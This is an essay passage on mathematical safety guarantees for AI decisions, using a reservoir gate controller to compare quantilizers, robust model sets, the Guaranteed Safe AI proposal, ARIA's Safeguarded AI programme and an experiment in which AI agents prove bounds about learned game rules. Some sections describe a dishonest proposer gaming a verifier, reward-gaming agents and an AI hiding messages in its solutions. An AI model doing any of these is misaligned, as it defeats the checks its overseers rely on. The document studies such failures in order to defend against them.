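If the model's value for *every* action is within some limit of the true value, any action the proposer picks is overrated by at most that limit, however it searched and even if it is dishonest. A limit on the *average* error gives much less protection. The bad schedules are each overrated by 10.01, so the average over all 1,000 schedules is only 0.1001, but the maximizer picks one of the bad schedules and gets the full error of 10.01.

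The transfer bound therefore needs an *e* that is valid for every action the proposer could submit. For a schedule with a proved value of 0.5, an error of more than about 0.0005 in the probability of a break could make holding the better choice. If the builders accept that they could be wrong by 0.01 about some schedules and apply this limit to all of them, no schedule passes and the gate never opens.

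They can do better by setting a separate limit *e(a)* for each action and requiring a proof of

$$EU_M(a) - e(a)\,R \geq 0.$$

A familiar schedule worth 0.5 with a limit of 0.0002 still passes, at about 0.3, while a rhythmic schedule with a limit of 0.01 fails, at -9.01. This method is close to worst-case planning, in which the agent judges an action by its lowest value over a set of models. But someone has to know which schedules need the loose limit without having thought of waves.

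Testing every situation is one way to find out, but it soon requires a large number of tests. Aguilar Martín compares the two kinds of guarantee for games with hidden information, where a program must also work out what cards the opponent might hold. Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, has only 12 situations in which a player may have to make a decision. A test of 80 random games visits all of them with a probability of at least 99.7%, so a program that passes is almost certainly right in all of them. Leduc poker, which uses six cards, has 576 such situations, and covering them all takes about 27,000 games.

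A guarantee about the average game is easier to obtain. If we settle on the program before testing it, and it then passes on *N* random games, we can be 95% confident that at most 3/*N* of random games would reveal an error. For 8,000 games of Leduc poker, this is less than 0.04%. But a skilled player can steer the game towards the errors and, in the worst case, reach them 6,561 times as often as a random player. The guarantee is then useless because the limit is above 100%.

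Aguilar Martín built a small game, Beacon, to show that this can happen. A deliberately faulty program made no mistakes in 8,156 checks across 2,000 random games, but the planner that relied on it lost every game. When a trusted planner played one of the 2,000 test games, the test revealed the fault. This precaution is sensible and takes little work, but the trusted planner had the true rules of the game, which nobody has for the levee.

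### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler recommend treating estimates sceptically by combining them with a prior expectation of how good such options usually are. Suppose the true values of 1,000 options have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors also have a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking option will have an estimate of about 4.6. Applying Bayes' rule halves every estimate, which gives 2.3 for this option, its true value on average. The correction is the same for ten options as for a million, because it depends only on how noisy the estimates are.

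Halving every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged, though it may stop an action from meeting a required bound. But shrinkage can change the ranking when the errors have a recognisable pattern. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, the true values are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and every estimate is too high or too low by exactly 10. An estimate of 9 almost certainly means the true value is -1, and an estimate of -9 almost certainly means it is 1. Someone who knows the pattern should therefore prefer the option estimated at -9.

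Builders could put shrunken estimates into the definition of *EU* without changing the checker, but the guarantee would then depend on the prior used for the shrinking. A Bayesian agent never expects, by its own probabilities, to be disappointed on average, just as Dawid's forecaster is always certain of being well calibrated. Demski and Garrabrant add that the correct Bayesian estimate is often too hard to compute. They also doubt that a prior can account for the flaws in proposals that a search has optimised to score well under that same prior.

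The rhythmic schedules show how much the choice of schedule depends on the prior. If the controller moves every score halfway towards the average, the bad schedules still rank first. If the builders instead give each schedule that scores 1.0 only a 5% probability of a hidden harm of this size, its expected value drops to just under 0.5, and the best of the sound schedules ranks first.

### Quantilizers

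In 2016, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed replacing the search for the best action with a *quantilizer*. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely human operators are to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to their base probabilities. With *q* = 0.01, it picks from the top 1%.

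The guarantee follows from one observation. Since the quantilizer redistributes the probability of the discarded actions over the fraction *q* that it keeps, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. Let the cost of an action be the amount by which the model overrates it. If no cost is negative, then

$$\text{expected cost of the quantilizer} \leq \frac{1}{q} \times \text{expected cost of the base distribution}.$$

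Nobody has to know which actions are costly. MIRI reports that quantilizing is also optimal among strategies whose cost stays low in this sense.

Suppose human operators use a rhythmic schedule in one release out of 100,000, because it is an odd way to operate a gate. The model's error then averages 10.01/100,000, or about 0.0001, per release by the operators. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected error is at most 100 times that, or about 0.01. The rhythmic schedules rank highest, but they make up only a thousandth of the top 1%. If the rest of the top 1% is worth about 0.5, the quantilizer's choice is really worth about 0.49 on average, while the maximizer's is worth -9.01.

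If the base distribution instead gives all 1,000 schedules equal probability, the top 1% consists of exactly the ten rhythmic schedules. The expected cost under the base distribution is 0.1001, so the bound is 10.01, and the quantilizer's expected cost equals that bound.

Demski and Garrabrant describe *q* as a knob that seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the system fails, possibly quite suddenly. If the builders in the first example lower *q* from 0.01 to 0.0001, the average score in the model rises from 0.50 to 0.55, but rhythmic schedules then make up a tenth of the choices and the real value falls to -0.45.

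A proof about a single action can't show that the proposer picked it at random, so a quantilizing controller needs a trusted component to draw actions at random. In a simple version, this component draws 100 actions from the base distribution, and the proposer chooses one and supplies a proof that it beats holding. No action can be chosen more often than it appears in the draw, so the expected cost is at most 100 times the base cost, even if a dishonest proposer always picks the worst of the 100.

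Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with badly chosen goals. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward instead of for staying up and making progress. Agents trained to maximise the stated reward gamed it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better by the designer's real standard. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation of human players at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers had to learn from recorded games, and the top 1% of the 380 pinball games is only about four games, which is little data.

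Carey also shows why the costs must not be negative. If the model underrates some actions by up to *c*, these can offset overrated actions in the base distribution's average cost, and the ranking may then discard the underrated ones. The expected cost can reach *k*/*q* + (1 - *q*)*c*/*q*, where *k* is the average cost under the base distribution. With *q* = 0.01, *c* = 0.1 and *k* = 0, the expected cost can still be 9.9. If there is no limit on how much the model underrates actions, there is no guarantee.

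The bound also applies to only one choice at a time. If a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 makes each choice separately, the sequence can become 100<sup>10</sup> times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If the agent instead draws a complete ten-step plan at once and follows it without choosing again, the factor is still 100. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Demski and Garrabrant also note that a quantilizer has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers.

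Even for a single choice, the guarantee holds only if the base distribution's real expected cost is low. No proof inside the model can establish that, so the evidence has to come from what happened when people acted. To keep the quantilizer's expected cost below 0.5 when *q* is 0.01, the base cost must be below 0.005, which means the chance of an unmodelled levee break can be no more than about one in 200,000 releases. By the 3/*N* rule, 95% confidence in that figure takes about 600,000 recorded releases without such a break. Those releases must also have been made under conditions like tonight's, since operators who were safe when the river was low may not be safe when it is high.

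## Proving the bound for a whole set of models

Few reservoirs will ever have 600,000 recorded releases, so the builders may be unable to defend any single figure for the levee. They can instead choose a set of models and require a proof that covers every model in it. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set and *b* is the required bound, the target theorem becomes

$$EU_M(a) \geq b \quad \text{for every } M \in \mathcal{M}.$$

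A proof can bound expected utility for a whole set of models without assigning probabilities to them. Suppose the engineers can't agree that the levee has a 1% probability of being weak, but do agree that the probability is between 0 and 5%. A weak levee breaks in one release out of a hundred, so if *w* is the probability that it is weak, the expected utility of releasing is 1 - 10.01*w*. This falls as *w* rises, so its lowest value in the range is 1 - 0.5005 = 0.4995, at *w* = 0.05. That bound holds for all of the infinitely many models in the range. Releasing is better than holding until *w* reaches about 0.0999, so it would still be better if the true probability were almost twice the engineers' upper limit.

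An average of numbers that are all at least 0.4995 is also at least 0.4995. The bound therefore holds for every prior over the set, so engineers who disagree about the prior can accept the same theorem. The transfer bound is another theorem of this kind, where the set contains all distributions within a distance *e* of one model.

A larger set gives a weaker bound. If the set includes every probability of a break from 0 to 1, the worst value of releasing is -1,000, and the controller can justify only the fallback. Hansen and Marinacci (2016) similarly warn in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* that economists who allow for too many ways a model could be wrong may have little of value to say about the decision.

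The theorem still doesn't bound the value of releasing at this particular levee, because a range of priors, though more cautious than a single prior, is still an opinion. With *w* between 0 and 0.05, the chance of a break is at most 0.0005 in every model in the set, but if the levee is in fact weak, the chance is 0.01. A bound for this levee requires a set that includes both the sound levee and the weak one, and with that set the gate stays shut.

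### Comparing actions within each model

So far, holding has been worth 0 in every model. Now suppose the builders keep the original figure of 0.0001 for the levee but add the earthquake, which floods the town under either action and has a chance between 0 and 0.002. Holding is then worth between -2 and 0, and releasing is worth between about -1.10 and 0.90.

Within any single model, releasing is better than holding by at least 0.898. A cautious builder might also demand that releasing at its worst beat holding at its best. Releasing fails that test, because its worst value is -1.10 and holding's best is 0. But the first value is from the model with the highest earthquake risk and the second is from a model with none, and both models can't be true on the same night. Holding would fail the same test even against itself, since its worst value is -2.

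Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, show how serious this mistake can be when a policy runs for many steps. In their example, a new policy improves on the current one, the baseline, in a state that the model describes exactly. Both policies then take the same action in a state that the model describes poorly. If one model is true, the new policy earns 11 and the baseline earns 10. If the other is true, they earn -9 and -10. The new policy is better by 1 in both cases, but the worst-against-best test rejects it because it compares the new policy's -9 with the baseline's 10.

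They recommend choosing the policy π whose smallest advantage over the baseline is as large as possible:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \big[EU_M(\pi) - EU_M(\text{baseline})\big]$$

The baseline has an advantage of 0 over itself, so the chosen policy's smallest advantage is never negative. If the true model is in the set, the chosen policy does at least as well as the baseline in reality. Comparing the two policies' worst values doesn't guarantee this. For example, a policy worth -1 in one model and 0 in another has a better worst case than a baseline worth -2 and 1, but the baseline is better in the second model.

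The suggester-verifier design compares an action with its fallback inside one model, so the builders only need to require the same inequality for every model in the set. However, Petrik and colleagues prove that finding a policy's smallest advantage over the fallback across the set is NP-hard, even when the policy is fixed. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds, some true theorems of this kind have no short proofs, and in those cases the agent will take the fallback although a better action exists. The problem becomes tractable when the builders know the fallback's effects exactly, for example because holding is certain to be worth 0.

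The best policy may also have to be random. In another of their examples, one action gains 1 over the baseline in the first model and nothing in the second, while another action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an expected gain of ½ in both models. An agent that relies on this guarantee needs a trusted source of randomness, as a quantilizer does.

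In their method, the set consists of all models within a specified distance of an estimate, and the builders can calculate that distance from data. The guarantee is therefore statistical, because the set contains the true model with probability at least 1 - δ, where δ is the risk of error that the builders accept. For the levee, with δ = 5% and a tolerable error of 0.0009, their formula requires about three million recorded releases. After about 3,000 releases without a break, the 3/*N* rule gives 95% confidence that the chance of a break is below 0.001. The general formula requires many more releases because it bounds the errors in all outcomes, common or rare.

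### Fearing that every model is wrong

A worst case over a set gives no protection against anything outside it. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, propose a rule for people who have several well-motivated models and suspect that none of them is correct. It considers every possible probability distribution, but adds a penalty that grows with the distribution's distance from the set. In its most tractable form, the value of an action is

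$$V(a) = \min_P \Big\{ EU_P(a) + \lambda \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} D(P\,\|\,M) \Big\}.$$

Here *P* runs over all distributions, *D* is relative entropy, and λ is a positive number. Distributions in the set carry no penalty. A lower λ reduces the penalty on distributions outside the set, so it represents a greater fear that the models are wrong. The general theory allows other measures of distance in place of λ*D*.

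Nobody has to search through all the distributions, because this version has a simpler equivalent that uses only the models in the set:

$$V(a) = \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\{ -\lambda \ln \sum_x M_a(x)\, e^{-U(x)/\lambda} \Big\}$$

In this formula, *M<sub>a</sub>(x)* is the probability that the model *M* gives to outcome *x* if the agent takes action *a*. For the levee whose chance of breaking is at most 0.0005, it gives the following values:

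| λ | Value of releasing |
|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.4995 |
| 10,000 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 500 | -0.60 |
| 100 | -249 |

Holding is worth 0 at every λ, so the controller should release if λ is above about 800. At λ = 1,000, the distribution that determines the value gives the levee a 0.00136 chance of breaking, nearly three times the highest chance in the set. Releasing is worth -0.36 under that distribution, and adding the penalty of 0.50 brings the total to 0.14.

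With an infinite λ, the rule becomes the ordinary worst case over the set. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that this is the only version of the rule in which the decision-maker always prefers one action to another when it has higher expected utility under every model in the set. They call such a decision-maker neutral about misspecification. At λ = 500, the controller keeps the gate shut even though releasing has higher expected utility under every model. A bound proved for a set of models therefore accounts for disagreement among the models, but not for the possibility that they are all wrong.

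The formula can also be turned into a guarantee that weakens gradually outside the set. *V(a)* is a minimum over all distributions, including the true one, so

$$EU_{\text{true}}(a) \geq V(a) - \lambda D,$$

where *D* is now the relative entropy between the true distribution and the nearest model. With λ = 1,000, this shows that releasing beats holding for any chance of a break up to about 0.0009, although the set itself stops at 0.0005. The ordinary worst-case theorem would not cover the difference.

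Choosing λ still requires judgement, because the theory explains what λ means but does not determine its value, and the choice between 500 and 1,000 decides whether the gate opens. The rule also ignores any event to which every model gives zero probability, however low λ is, because any distribution that allows the event has infinite relative entropy. For example, a controller with only one model, in which the levee never breaks, will value a release at exactly 1 for every λ.

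### Hypotheses that leave things open

In infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, a single hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability for everything the agent might observe, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can restrict some features of the world and leave others open. For example, it might limit the chance of a break to one in 2,000 releases without restricting the rainfall. The agent judges a policy by its lowest expected utility over the set.

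The theory's guarantees are regret bounds, which limit how far a learning agent falls short of some benchmark over time. The bounds hold if the real environment satisfies at least one of the agent's hypotheses. This is a much weaker assumption than requiring one of the hypotheses to describe the world completely, which Demski and Garrabrant consider impossible for an agent smaller than its world. A short list of partial hypotheses can include a true one even if nobody could write a complete description of the world.

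The agent learns to do about as well as the best policy is guaranteed to do under a true hypothesis. If that hypothesis limits breaks to one in 2,000 releases, the best policy is guaranteed only 0.4995 per release, even if the actual levee never breaks and each release earns 1. Learning also takes trial and error, so the agent needs to be able to recover from its mistakes. If the first bad release destroys the town for good, a regret bound over thousands of nights is of little use.

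### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

The most prominent plan for using theorems about sets of models is in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. They argue that testing alone isn't enough to assure the safety of powerful AI systems, because testers may miss failures and an AI may behave differently once deployed. They say safety-critical AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee, as aircraft and nuclear plants do.

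Besides the AI, such a system has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification defines which effects on the world are acceptable, and the verifier uses the world model to establish how well the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification. For the reservoir, the specification could be that tonight's chance of a broken levee is at most 0.001. If that chance is at most 0.0005 with a release, according to the world model, the verifier can approve the release.

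This specification concerns only harm, so a plan that releases water for no reason could still pass. The target theorem of a suggester-verifier agent weighs harm against benefit. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow specifications based on bounded rewards, so the expected-utility theorem is one possible case of their scheme.

The world model can be a single model, a distribution over models, or a set. It should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overapproximate those effects. A sound overapproximation allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. Human behaviour may be too complex for a model to be both accurate and understandable, so one proposal is to specify a set of possible behaviours and verify safety for each of them. For example, a reservoir model could let the anglers stand anywhere on the gravel banks instead of predicting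 where they will be.

The word "guarantee" covers results of very different strength. The strongest is a proof that the system always meets the specification in the model, or a proved upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. A weaker kind is an estimate that approaches a correct limit as the computer runs longer, but can still be badly wrong when somebody has to decide whether to open the gate.

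Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. First, the model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy. If there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for *n* steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 - ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. For ε = 0.001, that is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. The guarantee is appropriately weaker when the model is less reliable, but somebody has to supply ε, as with *e* in the transfer bound.

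Their second reply is that an AI can pose a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a guarantee has to rule out harm from every schedule the proposer might submit. That can require much more knowledge than someone who wants to flood the town needs, since they only have to predict the effects of one schedule that works. The third reply, that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, has become central to the dispute over what these guarantees are worth.

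### Guarantees or estimates

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that the proofs "will not be guarantees about the world itself", but about simplified and uncertain representations of it. Nora Ammann, who worked on the proposal with Dalrymple, quotes this objection and replies to it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). One of Dickson's examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop the software. Dickson thinks it would be much more reasonable to use formal models to roughly estimate failure rates.

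Ammann answers that Dickson sets up a false choice between complete certainty and mere estimates, because a verifier can also prove a limit, such as a chance of at most 1% that some component overheats. That is true, but it addresses a different complaint, since a proof that the chance of overheating is at most 1% depends on the model just as much as a proof that overheating never happens.

Her better argument is that a model can be accurate without being exact. If a model puts the temperature below 50 degrees and the real temperature is 31, the model is right, though useless for predicting the temperature. Similarly, if a levee breaks once in 5,000 releases, the original figure of 0.0001 is wrong, but the break rate is within a limit of 0.0005, so the proof for the set still holds for the actual gate. Dickson's objection that a model is always approximate therefore doesn't show that a theorem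 about a set must fail in reality, since it fails only if the truth lies outside the set.

Ammann's virus example shows how hard it can be to ensure that the set of models includes the true one. She suggests that we could guarantee a virus can't infect people by checking each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any pair might let it in. This would take a model of only a tiny patch of membrane, not a whole human body. Because the check overapproximates the ways a virus could get in, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. But influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a model that included only the proteins would miss this route into the cell. The model has to include every such route, and biologists can't use the check to find out whether they have listed them all.

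Ammann also mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The engineers imitated the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, and the robot learned to beat most human players. She acknowledges that this approximation has no certified error limit. The robot's success is good evidence that rough models can be useful, but not that anyone can turn them into sound models.

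Her other main defence, like Dalrymple's, is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions that could be wrong. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a self-driving car has covered a million miles without trouble, but that record may stop being informative if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. A proof based on a set of driver behaviours can fail for the same reason, but at least a regulator can read the set and check whether it includes aggressive drivers. This is an advantage over an assumption hidden in test data and a reason to prefer proofs to tests, although it doesn't make any particular assumption more likely to be true. Someone who had never thought of waves wouldn't notice that the reservoir model omits them, even after reading it.

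Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in a talk that Ammann cites, argued that the weights of large neural networks are too complicated for formal reasoning. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that the proofs are about the world model and not the network, just as the checker never examines the proposer. A comment under her post, evidently also by Hatfield-Dodds, is more damaging. The commenter complains that advocates point to well-understood, closed domains when they discuss feasibility, but to dangers from powerful AI in general when they discuss importance, and calls the claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible "risible".

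Ammann concedes much of this. She thinks the approach works best in domains with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as managing electrical grids, and is unsuitable for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. Another commenter on her post asked how anyone could soundly overapproximate human psychology. Someone suggested assuming only that people are safe from messages shorter than *N* bits, and limiting the AI to that much communication. This avoids having to model psychology, but nobody knows a safe value of *N*.

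The one-bit version comes from Ammann's answer to the worry that an AI could hide harmful messages in its solutions. If the AI must prove that its solution is the only one that meets the specification, its only choice is whether to give that solution or decline. For the reservoir, this would stop a dishonest proposer from picking the worst of many acceptable schedules, but the model's errors could still lead to a bad one. If the specification asks for the schedule with the highest expected utility, and a fixed rule breaks ties, the unique answer is still one of the rhythmic schedules that the model overrates.

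Monitoring a system for anomalies is still useful when a guarantee is conditional, because the monitor can look for signs that the condition is false. Hatfield-Dodds therefore goes too far in also arguing that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. But the defenders' own plans include such monitors, so they can't regard the proof as sufficient on its own. A commenter who works on guaranteed safe AI agrees that the approach is one layer of protection among several, and considers the name a misnomer for that reason.

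### Can anyone show that a set contains the truth?

Ammann's defence depends on soundness. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that in some cases engineers could prove that a world model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Roughly, this means showing that whenever the laws allow the real system to change in some way, the simpler model allows a corresponding change. The proof then depends on the laws of physics instead of the engineers' judgement.

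However, the engineers can't work out the present state of the levee from the laws of physics. They can avoid assuming anything about the burrows by allowing every possible pattern of them, but some patterns would make the levee collapse, so the worst case would rule out every release. To get a useful bound, they have to exclude those patterns, and the laws of physics don't justify doing so.

Data can justify some exclusions, with a small chance of error, if the recorded conditions resemble tonight's. Collecting the data safely is harder, because the agent can't try the actions it is unsure about. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, study this problem for systems without randomness. Their model gives a set of possible next states for each state and action, and they call the model well-calibrated if this set always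 contains the real next state. An action is then safe if every possible next state is safe and leaves the agent another safe action.

The agent starts in a small region where it can prove that its actions are safe. Observations there narrow the model's sets, which may let the agent prove that a larger region is safe. Yang and colleagues prove that the region can't grow unless data from inside it also rule out possibilities outside it. This requires an assumption connecting the two, so they assume that similar actions in similar states have similar results, with a constant *L* limiting how quickly the results can change.

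In the experiments on standard control tasks, the safe region expanded without any violations. But if *L* is too low for the real system, the method can discard the true outcome and keep only false ones. The assumption of gradual change suits levees badly, because a levee that holds at a flow of 100 cubic metres per second may collapse at 101. An engineer who relied on it would exclude from the analysis the kind of failure that the proof was supposed to prevent.

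So every way of establishing soundness relies on a further premise about the world, although that premise can be much easier to defend than an exact model. Engineers who couldn't justify a break probability of exactly 0.0001 may have good evidence that it is below 0.0005. Sometimes they can also narrow the claim until the premise it needs is nearly certain. Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the proposal, points out in a comment on Ammann's post that a DNA synthesis machine can refuse every sequence that isn't on an approved list, so it doesn't have to work out which sequences are dangerous. Given a sound model of the machine's hardware, a proof could then show that it keeps to the list, while a biosafety board remains responsible for what is on it.

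### How ARIA changed course

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest test of the approach. It began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to use that success to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

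In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained the decision in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). General AI models had improved faster over the previous year than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He had already considered it more likely than not that ARIA would select no applicant. The programme would put more effort into its open-source tools for modelling and proof, and extend them from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and other areas.

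Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure. He explained the new priorities by saying that society had less time to prepare for advanced AI and that information technology offers quicker feedback than physical systems. As AI took on longer research tasks, people would also need better tools for overseeing its work.

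Ammann, who had become the programme's director, set out a second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It confirmed that £18 million intended for training specialised AI would go to the tools instead. Ammann now considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and the thesis dropped the plan to build it in favour of making society more resilient. Cybersecurity became the first application, because AI was making attacks easier and earlier projects had shown that verified software could withstand determined attackers.

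Neither document mentions doubts about world models as a reason for the change, so it would be wrong to treat the change as an admission that the critics were right. But the programme has moved first to the domain where its premises are easiest to defend, because programs follow formal rules far more closely than physical systems such as rivers do. A comment on Ammann's 2025 post had called better software security a great thing, but "not really an AI safety agenda".

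The programme still intends to reach energy grids, transport and medical devices as its tools improve. One form of specification in the second thesis limits the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, which resembles Petrik's comparison with a baseline. For scientific models with uncertain causes, such as those of climate or epidemics, Ammann expects that verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. In 1985, Smith proposed nearly the same change of wording for all program proofs. Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

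## Testing the premises a proof depends on

Hidden assumptions are easiest to find when researchers can compare the model with what it describes. This is much easier for a computer game than for a river, because the game's program contains all its rules. In *Algebraic World Model*, Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent learn the rules of unfamiliar games and then prove theorems about them. The games were deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always had the same result. The theorems were about the cost of winning, not expected utility, and involved no probabilities. But like proofs about expected utility, they relied on a model that might be wrong, and the researchers could check that model against the actual game.

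### Six valid proofs and two wrong bounds

The games come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles without instructions. In this test, the agent runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It explores a game and writes each rule it suspects as a short Python program. After every batch of moves, it tests these programs against everything it has seen, and it must revise or drop any that fail before it moves again. It then merges overlapping rules and translates the result into Lean.

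In the main test, a block must reach an exit before its budget runs out. It can move, grow, shrink, teleport and shoot gates open. Actions use up the budget, and collecting fuel restores ten units. Pan and colleagues searched the game program exhaustively and found that winning requires a budget of at least 19 on one level and 36 on a harder one. They set the budgets to 18 and 35, so neither level could be won. The agent, which did not know this, played each level in three separate runs of up to eight attempts. After each attempt, it had to say whether the level could be won and try to prove its answer.

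Losing eight times does not show that a level is impossible. A proof has to exclude every sequence of moves, including those nobody has tried. One way is to find a function *V* that assigns a number to each position, is at most 0 once the level is won, and never drops by more than a move costs:

$$V(w) \leq \text{cost}(w,a) + V(w')$$

Here *w'* is the position that follows *w* after action *a*. Adding these inequalities along any winning route shows that the route costs at least the value of *V* at the start. If that value is 19 and the budget is 18, no route can win.

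All six runs produced valid proofs in Lean:

| Level | Budget | True minimum cost | Minimum cost according to each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 18 | 19 | 19, 19, 20 |
| Harder | 35 | 36 | 36, 37, 47 |

Pan and colleagues count the 37 as correct because that run only added a charge for the winning move. The move is free in the game, but a player can't discover this on an unwinnable level. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also played the levels with ordinary coding tools instead of this procedure. They produced no proofs and one correct bound in twelve runs.

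The bounds of 20 and 47 were wrong because the learned rules excluded better routes. In the first case, the agent had not discovered that the block can collect fuel by growing over it. In the second, terrain had blocked a shot, but the agent attributed the failure to a limited range. Lean correctly accepted both proofs, because the bounds follow from the learned rules.

The verdict that the level could not be won within the budget was still correct in both runs. A level that takes 19 units can't be won with 18, and neither can one that takes 20. But with a budget of 19, the first proof would have wrongly implied that the level couldn't be won, as would the second with a budget of 40. The reservoir controller's margin gives it similar protection.

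Pan and colleagues then told the agent in these two runs that a lower-cost win existed, but not its cost or which rule was wrong. Within four more attempts, the agent had found the faulty rule in each run and proved a new bound. The new bounds, 19 and 37, again included a cost for the winning move. This is impressive, but the hint came from people who had searched the whole game. The reservoir's builders have no one to give them such a hint, and might not learn that their bound is wrong until the levee breaks.

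Finally, the researchers checked whether the proofs held for the games themselves by generating every move that the game program allows within the budget and testing the conditions each proof relied on. Five of the six proofs carried over to the game, two of them in repaired form. On the harder level, the researchers first had to extend the proofs to cover moves that the agent's models lacked. The sixth proof failed even though its bound of 19 was exactly right. Its model missed a refund and let the block collect fuel where the game does not. A correct bound therefore does not show that the rules behind it are correct.

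### Which omissions matter

A model can leave out a lot and still give a correct bound. Pan and colleagues call a learned model a "sufficient cover" of a task if it can reproduce, step by step, every optimal winning sequence in the real environment. If a proof shows that the task can't be won in such a model, it can't be won in the real environment either, because a winnable task would have an optimal winning sequence and the model would contain it.

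This condition is much weaker than requiring a sound overapproximation, which has to allow everything the real system can do. On the harder level, for example, some models left out that a block can turn on the spot when its path is blocked. No lowest-cost route uses that move, so the omission did not affect the bound. However, the condition is hard to check without access to the game program, because anyone who already knew the lowest-cost routes would not need a proof of their cost.

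A lower bound on cost is false if the model omits a way to win whose cost is below the bound. If the model instead includes a shortcut that doesn't exist, the bound might drop from 19 to 15, which is less useful but still true.

A lower bound on expected utility fails if the model omits ways to lose, such as the waves that break the levee. Omitting a benefit, such as a release helping the fish downstream, only makes the bound lower than it needs to be. For a single action, the bound holds if, for every number *u*, the model's probability of utility *u* or less is at least the true probability. We can then turn the model's distribution into the true one by moving probability only from worse outcomes to better ones, which cannot lower the expected utility. For the levee, the model's chance of a break must be at least the true chance.

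For the fallback, the dangerous mistake is the opposite one, including ways to lose that aren't real, because the target theorem compares the two actions. The rumor about the collapsing dam, for example, made holding look worse than flooding the town. Caution therefore means modeling releasing pessimistically and holding optimistically, though this will block some good releases, as in the earthquake example.

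The size of an omission also matters more for expected utility than for the bound in the game. One missing route can make that bound false, however unlikely a player is to find it. An overlooked 0.0001 chance of a flood lowers the expected utility of a release by only about 0.1.

### Using a proof to decide what to test

A formal proof contains a record of the rules it uses, and Pan and colleagues tested whether that record helps to find a faulty one. They took an accurate model of a level and made one rule wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 received the faulty model, a valid proof based on it, and access to the game. It had to find a real move whose result differed from the model's prediction, and merely naming the faulty rule did not count. On the easier level, with 50 moves per run, the results were:

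| Information given to Claude | Runs that exposed the wrong rule |
|---|---|
| All the rules, with the evidence for each | 16 of 42 |
| The same, plus a list of the rules used in the proof | 29 of 42 |
| The name of the faulty rule | 30 of 42 |

The list of rules used in the proof was nearly as useful as knowing the error in advance, partly because the researchers planted only errors that changed the minimum cost in the model. That made those rules a good place to look. Random moves exposed the error in 12 of 42 runs.

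The harder level gives much weaker evidence. With 5,000 moves per run, Claude succeeded in 1 of 21 runs without the list, 3 with it, and 5 when it knew which rule was faulty. In a separate comparison on that level, there were 5 successes in 42 runs without the list and 8 with it. Even someone who knows which premise is wrong may have trouble finding a situation that shows it.

Lean cannot test the premises a proof depends on. When researchers planted 18 wrong rules in three models, their verification procedure caught none of them. It did catch all 12 invalid proofs, and a separate audit flagged all six theorems that were true only because their assumptions could never be met.

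For the reservoir, the list would include the break probability of 0.0001 and the utility of a flood, but not a forecast of next summer's drought, because the proof never uses it. The engineers could then concentrate on the levee. Waves would not be on the list, because they are not in the model. The engineers might still discover them by testing the figure of 0.0001 under many gate schedules, since an omitted cause can make a number in a listed rule wrong.

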